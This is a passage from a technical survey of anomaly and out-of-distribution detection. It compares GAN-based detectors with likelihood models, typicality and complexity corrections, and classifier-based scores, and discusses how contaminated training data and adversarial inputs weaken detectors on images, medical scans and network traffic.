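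Comparison papers sometimes test a modified version of a method under its original name. *Industrial and Medical Anomaly Detection Through Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2023) compares GANomaly with PatchCore and a new GAN detector, but scores GANomaly by the difference between each image and its reconstruction, instead of the difference between latent vectors. *MedIAnomaly* keeps the latent score but runs GANomaly in training mode during testing. If the network uses *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations using the other images in the batch, an image's score depends on which images are tested with it.

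The choice of threshold can also inflate results. Frotscher and colleagues point out that studies of brain lesions usually pick the threshold that gives the best Dice score on the test set, which often contains only one type of lesion. A hospital could do this only if it already knew the diagnosis. Frotscher's team instead set one threshold for each method, using 92 separate scans that included all the lesion types. This made the biggest difference for small lesions.

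A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another. In tests by Lian and colleagues, PatchCore classified 81.6% of the healthy images as normal in OCT 2017, the source of its training images, but only 45.2% in another OCT collection and 13.6% in a set of retinal photographs. The detector EDC flagged every photograph in that set, yet its F1 score was 0.830 because 71% of the photographs showed disease. DRA had a lower F1 score, 0.793, even though it classified 90% of the healthy photographs as normal and flagged 68% of the diseased ones.

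There are better ways to set thresholds, even without real anomalies. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* retrained f-AnoGAN and five other methods on the same data split. It set image-level thresholds using normal scans and artificially altered ones, and set pixel-level thresholds on reconstruction error so that 1% of normal pixels exceeded them. The artificial changes may not resemble real disease, but the thresholds don't depend on the test anomalies.

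### The remaining case for GANs

GAN detectors need no pretrained network, which could be an advantage for images that look nothing like photographs. But other methods share this advantage. The strongest of them in *MedIAnomaly* include AE-U, an autoencoder that also predicts how uncertain it is about each pixel. AE-U divides the squared error at a pixel by the predicted variance σ², so an error counts for less where normal images vary a lot:

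A(x) = average over pixels of (x − x̂)² / σ²

AE-U scored 0.865 on the RSNA X-rays and 0.944 on the Brain Tumor scans, compared with 0.808 and 0.844 for f-AnoGAN. AE-U did better than f-AnoGAN on four of the seven datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. Its network is less than a tenth the size, needs no discriminator and trains in a single stage.

Speed no longer sets GANs apart, although it was a strong reason to choose f-AnoGAN over AnoGAN's search. According to *MedIAnomaly*, f-AnoGAN needs about 6.9 billion operations per image, nearly four times as many as the ResNet18 detector, even though the latter works on larger images. GANomaly needs only 37 million, but the plain autoencoder needs 30 million and is about as accurate on average. Diffusion models are much slower because they run a large network many times for each image, so a GAN may still be preferable to them where time is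 short.

The third argument is that a GAN produces a normal version of the image, which can show the user why the image was flagged. PatchCore produces no such version, and Bao and colleagues describe its anomaly maps as very coarse. But the normal version is useful only if it differs from the input in the right places. On the BraTS2021 scans, f-AnoGAN's best possible Dice score for outlining tumours was 0.285, compared with 0.392 for the plain autoencoder. Marking the brightest pixels, without any model, scored 0.587 because tumours appear bright in these scans. An autoencoder trained to remove artificial noise scored 0.711, and it also produces a normal-looking version of the scan.

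## Do these detectors recognise out-of-distribution inputs?

GAN-based detectors can recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) images that look very different from their training data, but they have done little better than chance on new objects photographed in a familiar style. Researchers usually test this by training a detector on one dataset, then using it to score held-out images from that dataset together with images from another.

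### Far and near cases

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out standard versions of this test. In one, a model trains on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The far OOD images are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes, which differ from the training images in both content and style. The near OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects and animals. An elephant, for example, is a near case because the training images include no elephants but do include similar photographs of horses and deer.

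The benchmark also avoids two common errors. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, since a detector should not be penalised for accepting images of classes it was trained on, such as dogs. They also supply separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test, because many earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images.

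Researchers do not agree on what makes a case near. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) counts unseen classes as near if they resemble the known ones in meaning. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), uses style instead, so pictures of clothing are a near case for a model of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make similarity hard to judge, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Lower scores on the near group are therefore partly a result of how the group was defined.

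Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a detector's measured performance depends on the benchmark. They criticised many benchmarks for relying on test images that are very different from the training data.

### House numbers that seem more likely than the training data

A model that estimates the probability density of its training data can give OOD inputs a higher density than new inputs from the training distribution, whereas density-based detection relies on OOD inputs getting a lower one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this for several pairs of datasets in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured −log₂ p(x) for each image, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower result means a higher likelihood. The average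 was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for images of house numbers from a different dataset, SVHN.

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value means that a typical house number gets about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. Models trained on pictures of clothing did the same with handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as it should.

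Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If a model has learned a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, its log density at x is a constant minus x²/8. The average log density is then the constant minus 0.5 for data with variance 4, like the training data, but the constant minus 0.125 for data with the same mean and variance 1. The data from the different distribution therefore get a higher likelihood, and over 3,072 independent values the difference of 0.375 adds up to 1,152. The researchers derived a similar formula for a simplified Glow and confirmed one of its predictions, that making images greyer raises their likelihood.

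### Typical images and simple images

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be one that samples almost never come near. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018), a later version of Choi and Jang's paper on ensembles, gives the example of 784 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at a distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the average of r² is 784, so a typical sample is about √784 = 28 from the origin.

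The density at a distance of 28 from the origin is only about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ of its value at the origin. Nearly all samples still lie at distances between 26 and 30, because there is vastly more space there than near the origin. The region that contains almost all samples is called the *typical set*. The origin lies far outside it, but a detector that flags only low densities would treat the origin as the most normal point.

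Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test that works in both directions. It computes the average of −log p(x) over a batch of M images and flags the batch if this differs too much from the average H over the training images:

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of pairs, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. A deployed system often has to judge one image at a time, so the weak result on pairs is a serious limitation. On CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of even batches of 150 images. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common.

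Another version of the test compares the length of an image's latent vector with the typical length. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, object that this ignores everything about the vector except its length. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length, even though four of its numbers are zero and the other is unusually large. Choi and colleagues tried such a test on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.744 on house numbers but only 0.229 on faces. Their own ensemble score, which subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across models from its average, reached 1.00 on house numbers, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance.

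Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argue instead that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. When they simplified images of random noise by replacing ever larger blocks of pixels with each block's average, the likelihood rose. Across datasets, the likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10 also correlated so strongly with compressed file size that file size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood does.

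They correct for this by subtracting the compressed size L(x), also in bits per pixel value:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose an image of a house number takes 2.4 bits per value under the model and 2.0 in a compressed file, while a CIFAR-10 image takes 3.5 under the model and 4.2 in a compressed file. Likelihood alone makes the house number look more normal. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's figure gives corrected scores of 0.4 for the house number and −0.7 for the CIFAR-10 image, so the house number now looks more unusual.

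With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers, but only from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. Even the 0.736 is too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with the training images instead of with new CIFAR-10 images. By this measure, new CIFAR-10 images, which are in-distribution, scored 0.618. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 scored only 0.535, compared with 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 images.

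### Do scores without a likelihood avoid the problem?

Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of both studies because GAN likelihoods are hard to evaluate. The GAN detectors never compute a density, so they cannot fail in exactly this way. But a simple image may also be easy to reconstruct, which would give it a low anomaly score for much the same reason.

Somepalli, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders*, trained their model on CIFAR-10 and used ALAD's anomaly score, the difference in discriminator features between an image and its reconstruction. House numbers tended to get lower anomaly scores than CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.442, which is worse than guessing but better than the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. They report the same tendency in ALAD itself and in many other detectors based on autoencoders.

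### The Adversarial Mirrored Autoencoder

The model in that experiment, the *Adversarial Mirrored Autoencoder* (AMA), combines an encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator D. As in ALAD, the discriminator compares the pair (x, x) with the pair (x, x̂), where x̂ = G(E(x)) is the reconstruction. AMA uses a Wasserstein objective for this, which Somepalli and colleagues call the *mirrored Wasserstein loss*:

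max over D of E[D(x, x) − D(x, x̂)]

D must satisfy the usual Lipschitz constraint for Wasserstein training, and the encoder and generator are trained to minimise the remaining difference. The pairing reveals reconstructions that look realistic but don't match the input, such as a cat reconstructed as an aeroplane.

AMA adds two kinds of artificial examples during training. The first comes from *simplex interpolation*, which takes the latent vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ of three training images and decodes a weighted average of them:

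x̂_inter = G((α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃) / (α₁ + α₂ + α₃))

The weights αᵢ are random numbers between 0 and 0.5. Training pushes the generator to make these blends look normal, so that the space between the training images also decodes to normal images. As published, however, the discriminator compares (x, x̂_inter) with (x, x), so it can reject a realistic blend simply because it differs from x.

*Atypical selection* supplies the negative examples. Most training images have latent vectors of length about √d, where d is the number of latent dimensions, so AMA draws random vectors slightly shorter or longer than this. The objective rewards the generator for decoding them into images that differ clearly from normal ones, as measured by the discriminator. This is meant to keep the region of latent space that produces normal images small.

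The anomaly score is also new. After training, AMA computes ALAD's score R(x) for all training images and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new image gets

A(x) = exp(−(R(x) − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Unlike the other scores, this one is low for anomalies. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, images with R = 4 and R = 16 are equally suspicious because both are three standard deviations from the mean, whereas ALAD would rate the image with R = 4 as very normal. This approach resembles the typicality test but uses reconstruction quality instead of likelihood.

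The table gives AUROCs for the full model, for the same model with ALAD's one-sided score, and for a version whose discriminator does not see pairs during training:

| Training data | OOD images | Full AMA | One-sided score | No pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.442 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, resized | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.526 |
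| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.501 | 0.510 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.503 |

The new score made a large difference only for house numbers. Training on pairs helped in almost every test, which is good evidence that the discriminator should check each reconstruction against its original. The artificial examples helped less. Without interpolation, the AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.820, and without the negative examples it fell to 0.861.

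AMA performs close to chance in the near case, with an AUROC of 0.551 on CIFAR-100. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that even people would struggle to tell which of the two datasets an image came from. AMA does much better on ImageNet, which is odd because those images also show everyday objects. Shrinking larger photographs may have left traces in the pixels that the detector could pick up.

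The good results also depended on some knowledge of the OOD images. Somepalli and colleagues used about 50 real anomalies to choose the best version of each model. They also used real anomalies to decide whether the negative latent vectors should be shorter or longer than usual. Shorter vectors worked best for CIFAR-10, and longer ones for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. Someone who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect could not choose the length this way.

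Somepalli and colleagues also tested AMA with one class of CIFAR-10 as the normal data and the other nine as anomalies. AMA averaged 0.669, compared with 0.601 for ALAD and 0.598 for AnoGAN. Skip-GANomaly scored 0.597 once they stopped running it in training mode during testing.

### A discriminator against a Bayesian network

A protected model's uncertainty can also indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with the output of a GAN's discriminator. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. To measure the network's uncertainty about an image, they drew 100 sets of weights and took the standard deviation of the 100 predictions. If three sets of weights gave predictions of 9.8, 10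 and 10.2, the uncertainty would be 0.2, while predictions of 4, 10 and 16 would give 6. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images exceeded it.

Two networks with similar architectures estimated the brightness of a spot in artificial 40×40-pixel greyscale images, half of which contained only background noise. Both trained on the same 10,000 images, and the results were averages over five training runs. The researchers made the test images gradually more unfamiliar, either by turning random pixels black or white or by blending in everyday photographs.

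The two methods gave similar results on the corrupted pixels, except when 5% to 30% of the pixels were corrupted. The GAN did better on the blended photographs. The Bayesian network's detection rate levelled off at 60% to 70%, although the paper's next sentence gives that range as the share of photographs the network missed.

A discriminator's output can therefore work well as an OOD score when the normal data are very uniform. However, the test was easy. It used everyday photographs, which look nothing like a bright spot on a noisy background, and included no OOD inputs that resembled the normal data. The Bayesian network has a practical advantage because one model estimates both the brightness and the uncertainty, whereas the GAN requires a separate network.

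### Generating examples for a classifier to be unsure about

A GAN can also help a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs by supplying training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, start from the problem that classifiers are often confident about inputs they have never seen. Their *confidence loss* trains a classifier to be correct on familiar images and undecided on unfamiliar ones:

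E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β E_out[KL(U ‖ P(y|x))]

The first average is over labelled training images and the second is over OOD examples. U gives every class the same probability, and β is a weight. With two classes, a prediction of 90% and 10% has a loss of about 0.51 in the second term, while a prediction of 50% each has a loss of zero. A detector can then flag any image whose highest class probability is low.

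This requires OOD examples, and Lee and colleagues argue that the best ones lie just outside the training data. They demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. A classifier trained with 100 OOD examples from a large square remained overconfident around the clusters. One trained with 100 examples from a smaller square close to the clusters was confident only near the data, even when tested across the whole large square.

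For images, a GAN generates the nearby examples. Its generator is trained to make images that the classifier labels with low confidence and the discriminator accepts as real. Together, these two objectives should push the generated images towards the edge of the training data. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. The discriminator's step raises the overall objective, which invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that training must converge because every step lowers it.

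The test measured the share of OOD images a detector catches when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. With scene photographs from the LSUN dataset as OOD images, the new training raised this share from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which still missed most of the scenes, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a house-number classifier.

A separate experiment used real images as the OOD examples, and the results depended heavily on which images were used. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as OOD examples caught 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of LSUN scenes, slightly fewer scenes than with ordinary training. The GAN's examples were therefore more useful for this classifier than real house numbers. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD examples caught all the LSUN scenes, so in that case real photographs worked at least as well as generated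 images.

However, the GAN may leave gaps in the boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) found that, even after much tuning, the generated examples lay close to the training data but did not surround it. The loss does not require them to, because a generator can satisfy both aims by producing examples along one part of the boundary. The paper promotes a competing method of generating examples, but this criticism follows from the objective itself.

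### Detectors that read the classifier

Most current OOD detectors for images are *post-hoc* methods, which compute a score from an already trained classifier and need no generator. *SABRE* (2026) divides the main ones into those that use the classifier's outputs and those that use its internal features.

The simplest output score is the highest class probability. A classifier computes its probabilities from unrestricted numbers called *logits*. The *energy score* uses the logits directly and equals log Σ exp(logit). Suppose one image has the logits 5, 1 and 0 and another has 1, −3 and −4. The highest probability is about 0.98 for both, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energy score is 5.02 for the first image and 1.02 for the second, which suggests that the second image activates the classifier much less strongly and may be unfamiliar.

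The best-known feature score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It records the average features μ_c of each class c and their shared covariance matrix Σ, then measures how far the features h of a new image lie from the nearest class:

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where normal images vary little. Other detectors instead measure the distance to the nearest training images.

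Unlike the GAN detectors, these methods use class labels. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs must learn features that distinguish animals, and these may also separate a cat from an unfamiliar animal. A GAN that treats all ten classes as one collection has less need to learn them. But Choi and colleagues point out that a classifier may also discard information it does not need. If the first pixel revealed the correct class, a classifier could ignore the rest of the image, and it would then be confident about any image with a familiar first pixel.

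On far cases, AMA's results are comparable with those of early classifier-based detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as OOD images, Choi and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.899 for ODIN, a refined version of the highest-probability score. AMA reached 0.958, though real anomalies were used to help choose the model. Somepalli and colleagues left classifier-based methods out of their comparison because these need labels, so the two approaches were not tested under the same conditions.

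The labels seem to help most on near cases. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds another signal to 18 post-hoc detectors and tests them with three standard OpenOOD classifiers. One improved detector, fDBD, reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 on near cases and 0.91 to 0.94 on far ones. The size of the gap from AMA's 0.551 is uncertain because that score comes from different datasets, but OpenOOD's ImageNet tests are hardly easier than CIFAR-10.

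Even the best classifier-based detectors make many errors on difficult images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds an OOD test from images in ImageNet's validation set and applies 21 post-hoc detectors to it. At a true positive rate of 95%, no combination of detector and classifier had a false positive rate below 64.4%. The classifier that did best on other OOD datasets had an average false positive rate of 21.2% on those datasets and 65.0% on the new test. Mahalanobis-type scores were the best or close to it for every classifier. Cleaning 11 older OOD datasets lowered the average false positive rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so faulty test images had made detectors look worse than they were.

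Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that no post-hoc detector performed best in every case. They also found that all current methods struggle when the test includes familiar objects with a changed appearance, such as a blurry dog, which a detector should accept. GAN detectors would probably struggle with these too, because blurring changes the pixels and may alter the reconstruction error.

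Good results on photographs may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026) notes that post-hoc detectors commonly exceed an AUROC of 0.85 on image benchmarks, especially on far-OOD inputs. It applies the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to networks that predict the properties of materials. When the researchers held out whole clusters of materials or sparse regions of the data as OOD inputs, the average AUROC stayed within about 0.05 of chance. On one of these splits, the network's predictions were slightly more accurate for the held-out materials than for the familiar ones, so the held-out materials may not have been very unfamiliar to the network.

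## What happens when training data are contaminated or inputs are chosen to deceive?

A detector trained only on normal data relies on its training set containing no anomalies and on nobody altering its inputs to fool it. If anomalies make up a few percent of the training set, detection can weaken considerably. Small, deliberate changes to inputs can make many detectors perform far worse than guessing.

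### How anomalies in the training set do harm

Contamination is hard to avoid because someone would have to recognise every anomaly to remove them all. A factory's pictures of good products may include unnoticed defects, and a recording of ordinary network traffic may include an attack in progress. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, note that studies usually test contamination levels of up to 20%. The median share of anomalies in the *ADBench* datasets is 5%.

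If a fraction ε of the training data are anomalies with density p⁻, the detector learns from the mixture

(1 − ε) p⁺(x) + ε p⁻(x)

The harm from contamination depends on how similar the anomalies are to one another. Suppose normal measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with a density of 0.1, and 2% of the training data are anomalies spread evenly between 20 and 20.1, with a density of 10. The mixture has a density of 0.098 at normal measurements and 0.2 at the anomalies, so even a perfect density model would rate the anomalies as more normal. If the same anomalies were spread evenly between 20 and 120, their density in the mixture would be only 0.0002.

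Reconstruction errors can be even more sensitive to contamination. Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, describe an extreme case in which every anomaly is the same completely black image, so a single black image in the training set can be enough to bring the error on all anomalies down to zero. They saw a similar effect in health records, where the anomalies were patients with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney disease. Because these patients resembled one another, adding 0.3% of them to the training set sharply reduced detection.

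Contamination can also raise the threshold if the held-back normal inputs contain anomalies. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 50 of 1,000 held-back inputs exceed it, and 30 of those 50 are unrecognised anomalies. The false alarm rate is then about 2% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses more anomalies than it would with a threshold set on clean data.

### Training the encoder on contaminated images

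Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg tried to make a GAN detector tolerate contamination in *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*. They trained the encoder E at the same time as the generator G, adding the loss

‖G(z) − G(E(G(z)))‖₁

which compares a generated image with its reconstruction. With this training, anomalies tended to get shorter latent vectors than normal images. The anomaly score therefore combines the shortness of the vector with a reconstruction error adjusted for contrast.

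The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, with cars as the normal class, and on microscope images, with living cells as normal and debris such as bubbles as anomalies. The table gives AUROCs for clean training data and for training data with 2% anomalies:

| Detector | Cars, 0% | Cars, 2% | Cells, 0% | Cells, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| f-AnoGAN, error adjusted for contrast | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
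| New method | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The new method scored highest throughout, but the evidence that it resists contamination is weak. On cars its score fell by 0.08, the largest drop in the table. On cells its score fell by only 0.01, but f-AnoGAN's fell by only 0.02, and with 512 test images such differences could be due to chance. The standard f-AnoGAN was already worse than guessing on clean data, so its score had little room to fall.

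### Later measurements

Tong and colleagues tested higher levels of contamination on MNIST, with one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. ALOCC is a reconstruction method with adversarial training. LAD, their own method, has a discriminator but no generator. The AUROCs are averages over the ten digits:

| Detector | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC | 0.694 | 0.511 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
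| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.832 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.822 |
| LAD | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.901 |

ALOCC fell almost to chance at 1%, though it was weak to begin with. LAD's discriminator f learns to tell the training images from damaged copies, made by shuffling small patches, under the same slope limit as in a Wasserstein GAN. Tong and colleagues prove that contamination changes its average scores only slightly if the damaged copies have the same distribution as the real anomalies. In that ideal case, the best discriminator does not change at all. With a fraction γ of anomalies in the training set, the objective is

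(1 − γ) E_normal[f] + γ E_anomaly[f] − E_anomaly[f] = (1 − γ)(E_normal[f] − E_anomaly[f])

This is the clean objective multiplied by a constant, so the same f maximises both. But shuffled patches don't look much like other digits, so the theory doesn't guarantee the good results on MNIST.

ALAD held up better than a plain autoencoder on network traffic. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, trained each detector 20 times at each contamination level and measured its average F1 score:

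| Dataset | Detector | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | ALAD | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
| KDD99 | Autoencoder | 0.938 | 0.827 | 0.714 | 0.699 |
| NSL-KDD | ALAD | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| NSL-KDD | Autoencoder | 0.942 | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.813 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | ALAD | 0.495 | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.350 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Autoencoder | 0.602 | 0.422 | 0.283 | 0.234 |

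On the last two datasets, the autoencoder did better than ALAD with clean data but worse at 12% contamination. This may be because GANs tend to leave out rare parts of their training data, which would help when the data are contaminated, but the study did not test this. Nkashama and colleagues got better results than ALAD with a simpler change, adding a penalty λ‖z − c‖² to the autoencoder's loss to draw all latent vectors z towards a learned centre c. At 12% contamination, this version scored 0.933, 0.918 and 0.420 on the three datasets.

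Newer detectors are also vulnerable. *ContraLog* (2026), which introduces a detector for computer logs, reports moderate losses up to 2% contamination and an F1 of only 0.621 at 5%. In Patra and Ben Taieb's tests, PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.705 at 10% contamination, far below the 0.987 that Song and colleagues measured with clean data. A defect stored in PatchCore's memory makes similar defects look normal. But the contamination test exaggerates this effect, because the defective images added to the training set also stayed in the test set, so PatchCore was tested on images it had already stored.

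### Cleaning the data or correcting the scores

One remedy is to remove suspected anomalies before training. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* without knowing how many anomalies the data contain. They train an autoencoder for only ten passes through the data and record how the similarity between each example and its reconstruction changes between passes. Anomalies tend to show unusual changes, so an Isolation Forest can pick many of them out. The procedure keeps at least 90% of the normal examples.

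Cleaning raised ALAD's F1 on eight of ten datasets, and its average F1 from 0.57 to 0.63. The size of the gain is uncertain because two tables in the paper are inconsistent. For heart recordings, the first implies a gain of 0.27 and the second gives 0.10. For credit card fraud, the first implies a gain of 0.10 and the second gives a loss of 0.01. Masakuna and colleagues also found that the cleaning method performs poorly above about 23% contamination and removes some examples even from clean data. If those examples are rare but normal, the detector may later raise false alarms on similar inputs.

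Another remedy leaves the trained detector alone and corrects its scores. Patra and Ben Taieb add evidence from a second source, for example CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, which compares each image with descriptions of normal and defective products. If s(x) is the detector's normality score and T(x) is the evidence, the corrected score is

s(x) + T(x)/β

where a smaller β gives the evidence more weight. This raised PatchCore from 0.705 to 0.865 on the contaminated MVTec AD data, but CLIP alone scored 0.863, so the contaminated detector added almost nothing. When the detector was better than CLIP, the correction could do harm. It lowered one detector, Reverse Distillation, from 0.863 to 0.778 on another set of product images.

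A third approach uses the contaminating anomalies. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time series, points out that models which treat contaminated data as normal will accept similar anomalies at test time. Its method estimates how each training example influences the model and relabels suspected anomalies as anomalies. It also needs some labelled anomalies, so it is unsuitable when only normal data are available.

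### Why small changes can deceive a detector

An attacker can deliberately contaminate the training set by slipping examples into it, or can alter the inputs without touching the training data. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, can make the detector accept an anomaly as normal or flag a normal input as anomalous.

Neural networks are vulnerable because many tiny changes to an input can add up. Suppose a score depends on 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and raising any one of them by 1 would move the score up or down by 0.01. Changing every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, is hardly visible. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, but changes chosen to all push the score in the same direction move it by 0.96. A detector can therefore tolerate random noise well and still be easy to deceive.

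Training against a discriminator does not require the anomaly score to stay steady when a real image is slightly altered. The discriminator is trained only on normal examples and the generator's output, and the generator does not produce slightly altered copies of real inputs. The discriminator's values away from the data are therefore largely arbitrary. f-AnoGAN's Wasserstein GAN limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, but this limit does not apply to the encoder and generator that produce the reconstruction.

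Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that an ideal generator produces anomalies that fool the discriminator, so its output already serves as adversarial examples. But their detector, ATD, also trains on altered versions of real normal images and real outliers.

### What robustness tests found

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested earlier OOD detectors, including several meant to be robust, on CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Almost all did worse than guessing. Earlier evaluations had reported better results because some allowed much smaller changes or altered only the OOD images, while others used attacks designed to fool the classifier instead of the detector.

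Anomaly detectors do no better. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.025 for PatchCore on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Three detectors trained to be robust scored 0.020, 0.269 and 0.296. They did better on MNIST, scoring 0.286, 0.662 and 0.773. The comparison includes no GAN detector, but there is little reason to expect one to do better.

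In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the outliers that each of 14 detectors rated as most normal. The search covered not only small pixel changes but also shifts and rotations, colour changes, and new images from a GAN trained on the outliers. The table gives AUROCs for six detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the outliers. Only ACET, ATOM and ROWL were trained on adversarial examples.

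| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Shifts and rotations | Colour changes | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

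The detectors trained on adversarial examples withstood small pixel changes much better than Outlier Exposure and CSI, but they were not consistently robust to other variations. CSI did best on shifts, rotations and colour changes, probably because its training included similar changes. These results are for the worst outliers that a long search could find, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector would fail on ordinary outliers.

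Yoon and colleagues also found that an outlier that fooled one detector often fooled others of a similar design, but that Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work very differently, each detected the outliers that the other handled worst. Combining different kinds of detector might therefore help, although an attacker who knew about the combination could look for inputs that fool both.

### Defences and their cost

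The usual defence is to train on altered inputs, so that small changes to an example have little effect on its score. This has an inherent limit when anomalies resemble normal inputs. Suppose a normal product has a measurement of 0, a defective one has a measurement of 1, and an attacker can change either by 0.6. The normal product can then appear as 0.6 and the defective one as 0.4, so no threshold classifies both correctly. A detector that has to tolerate larger changes must therefore miss more of the subtle defects.

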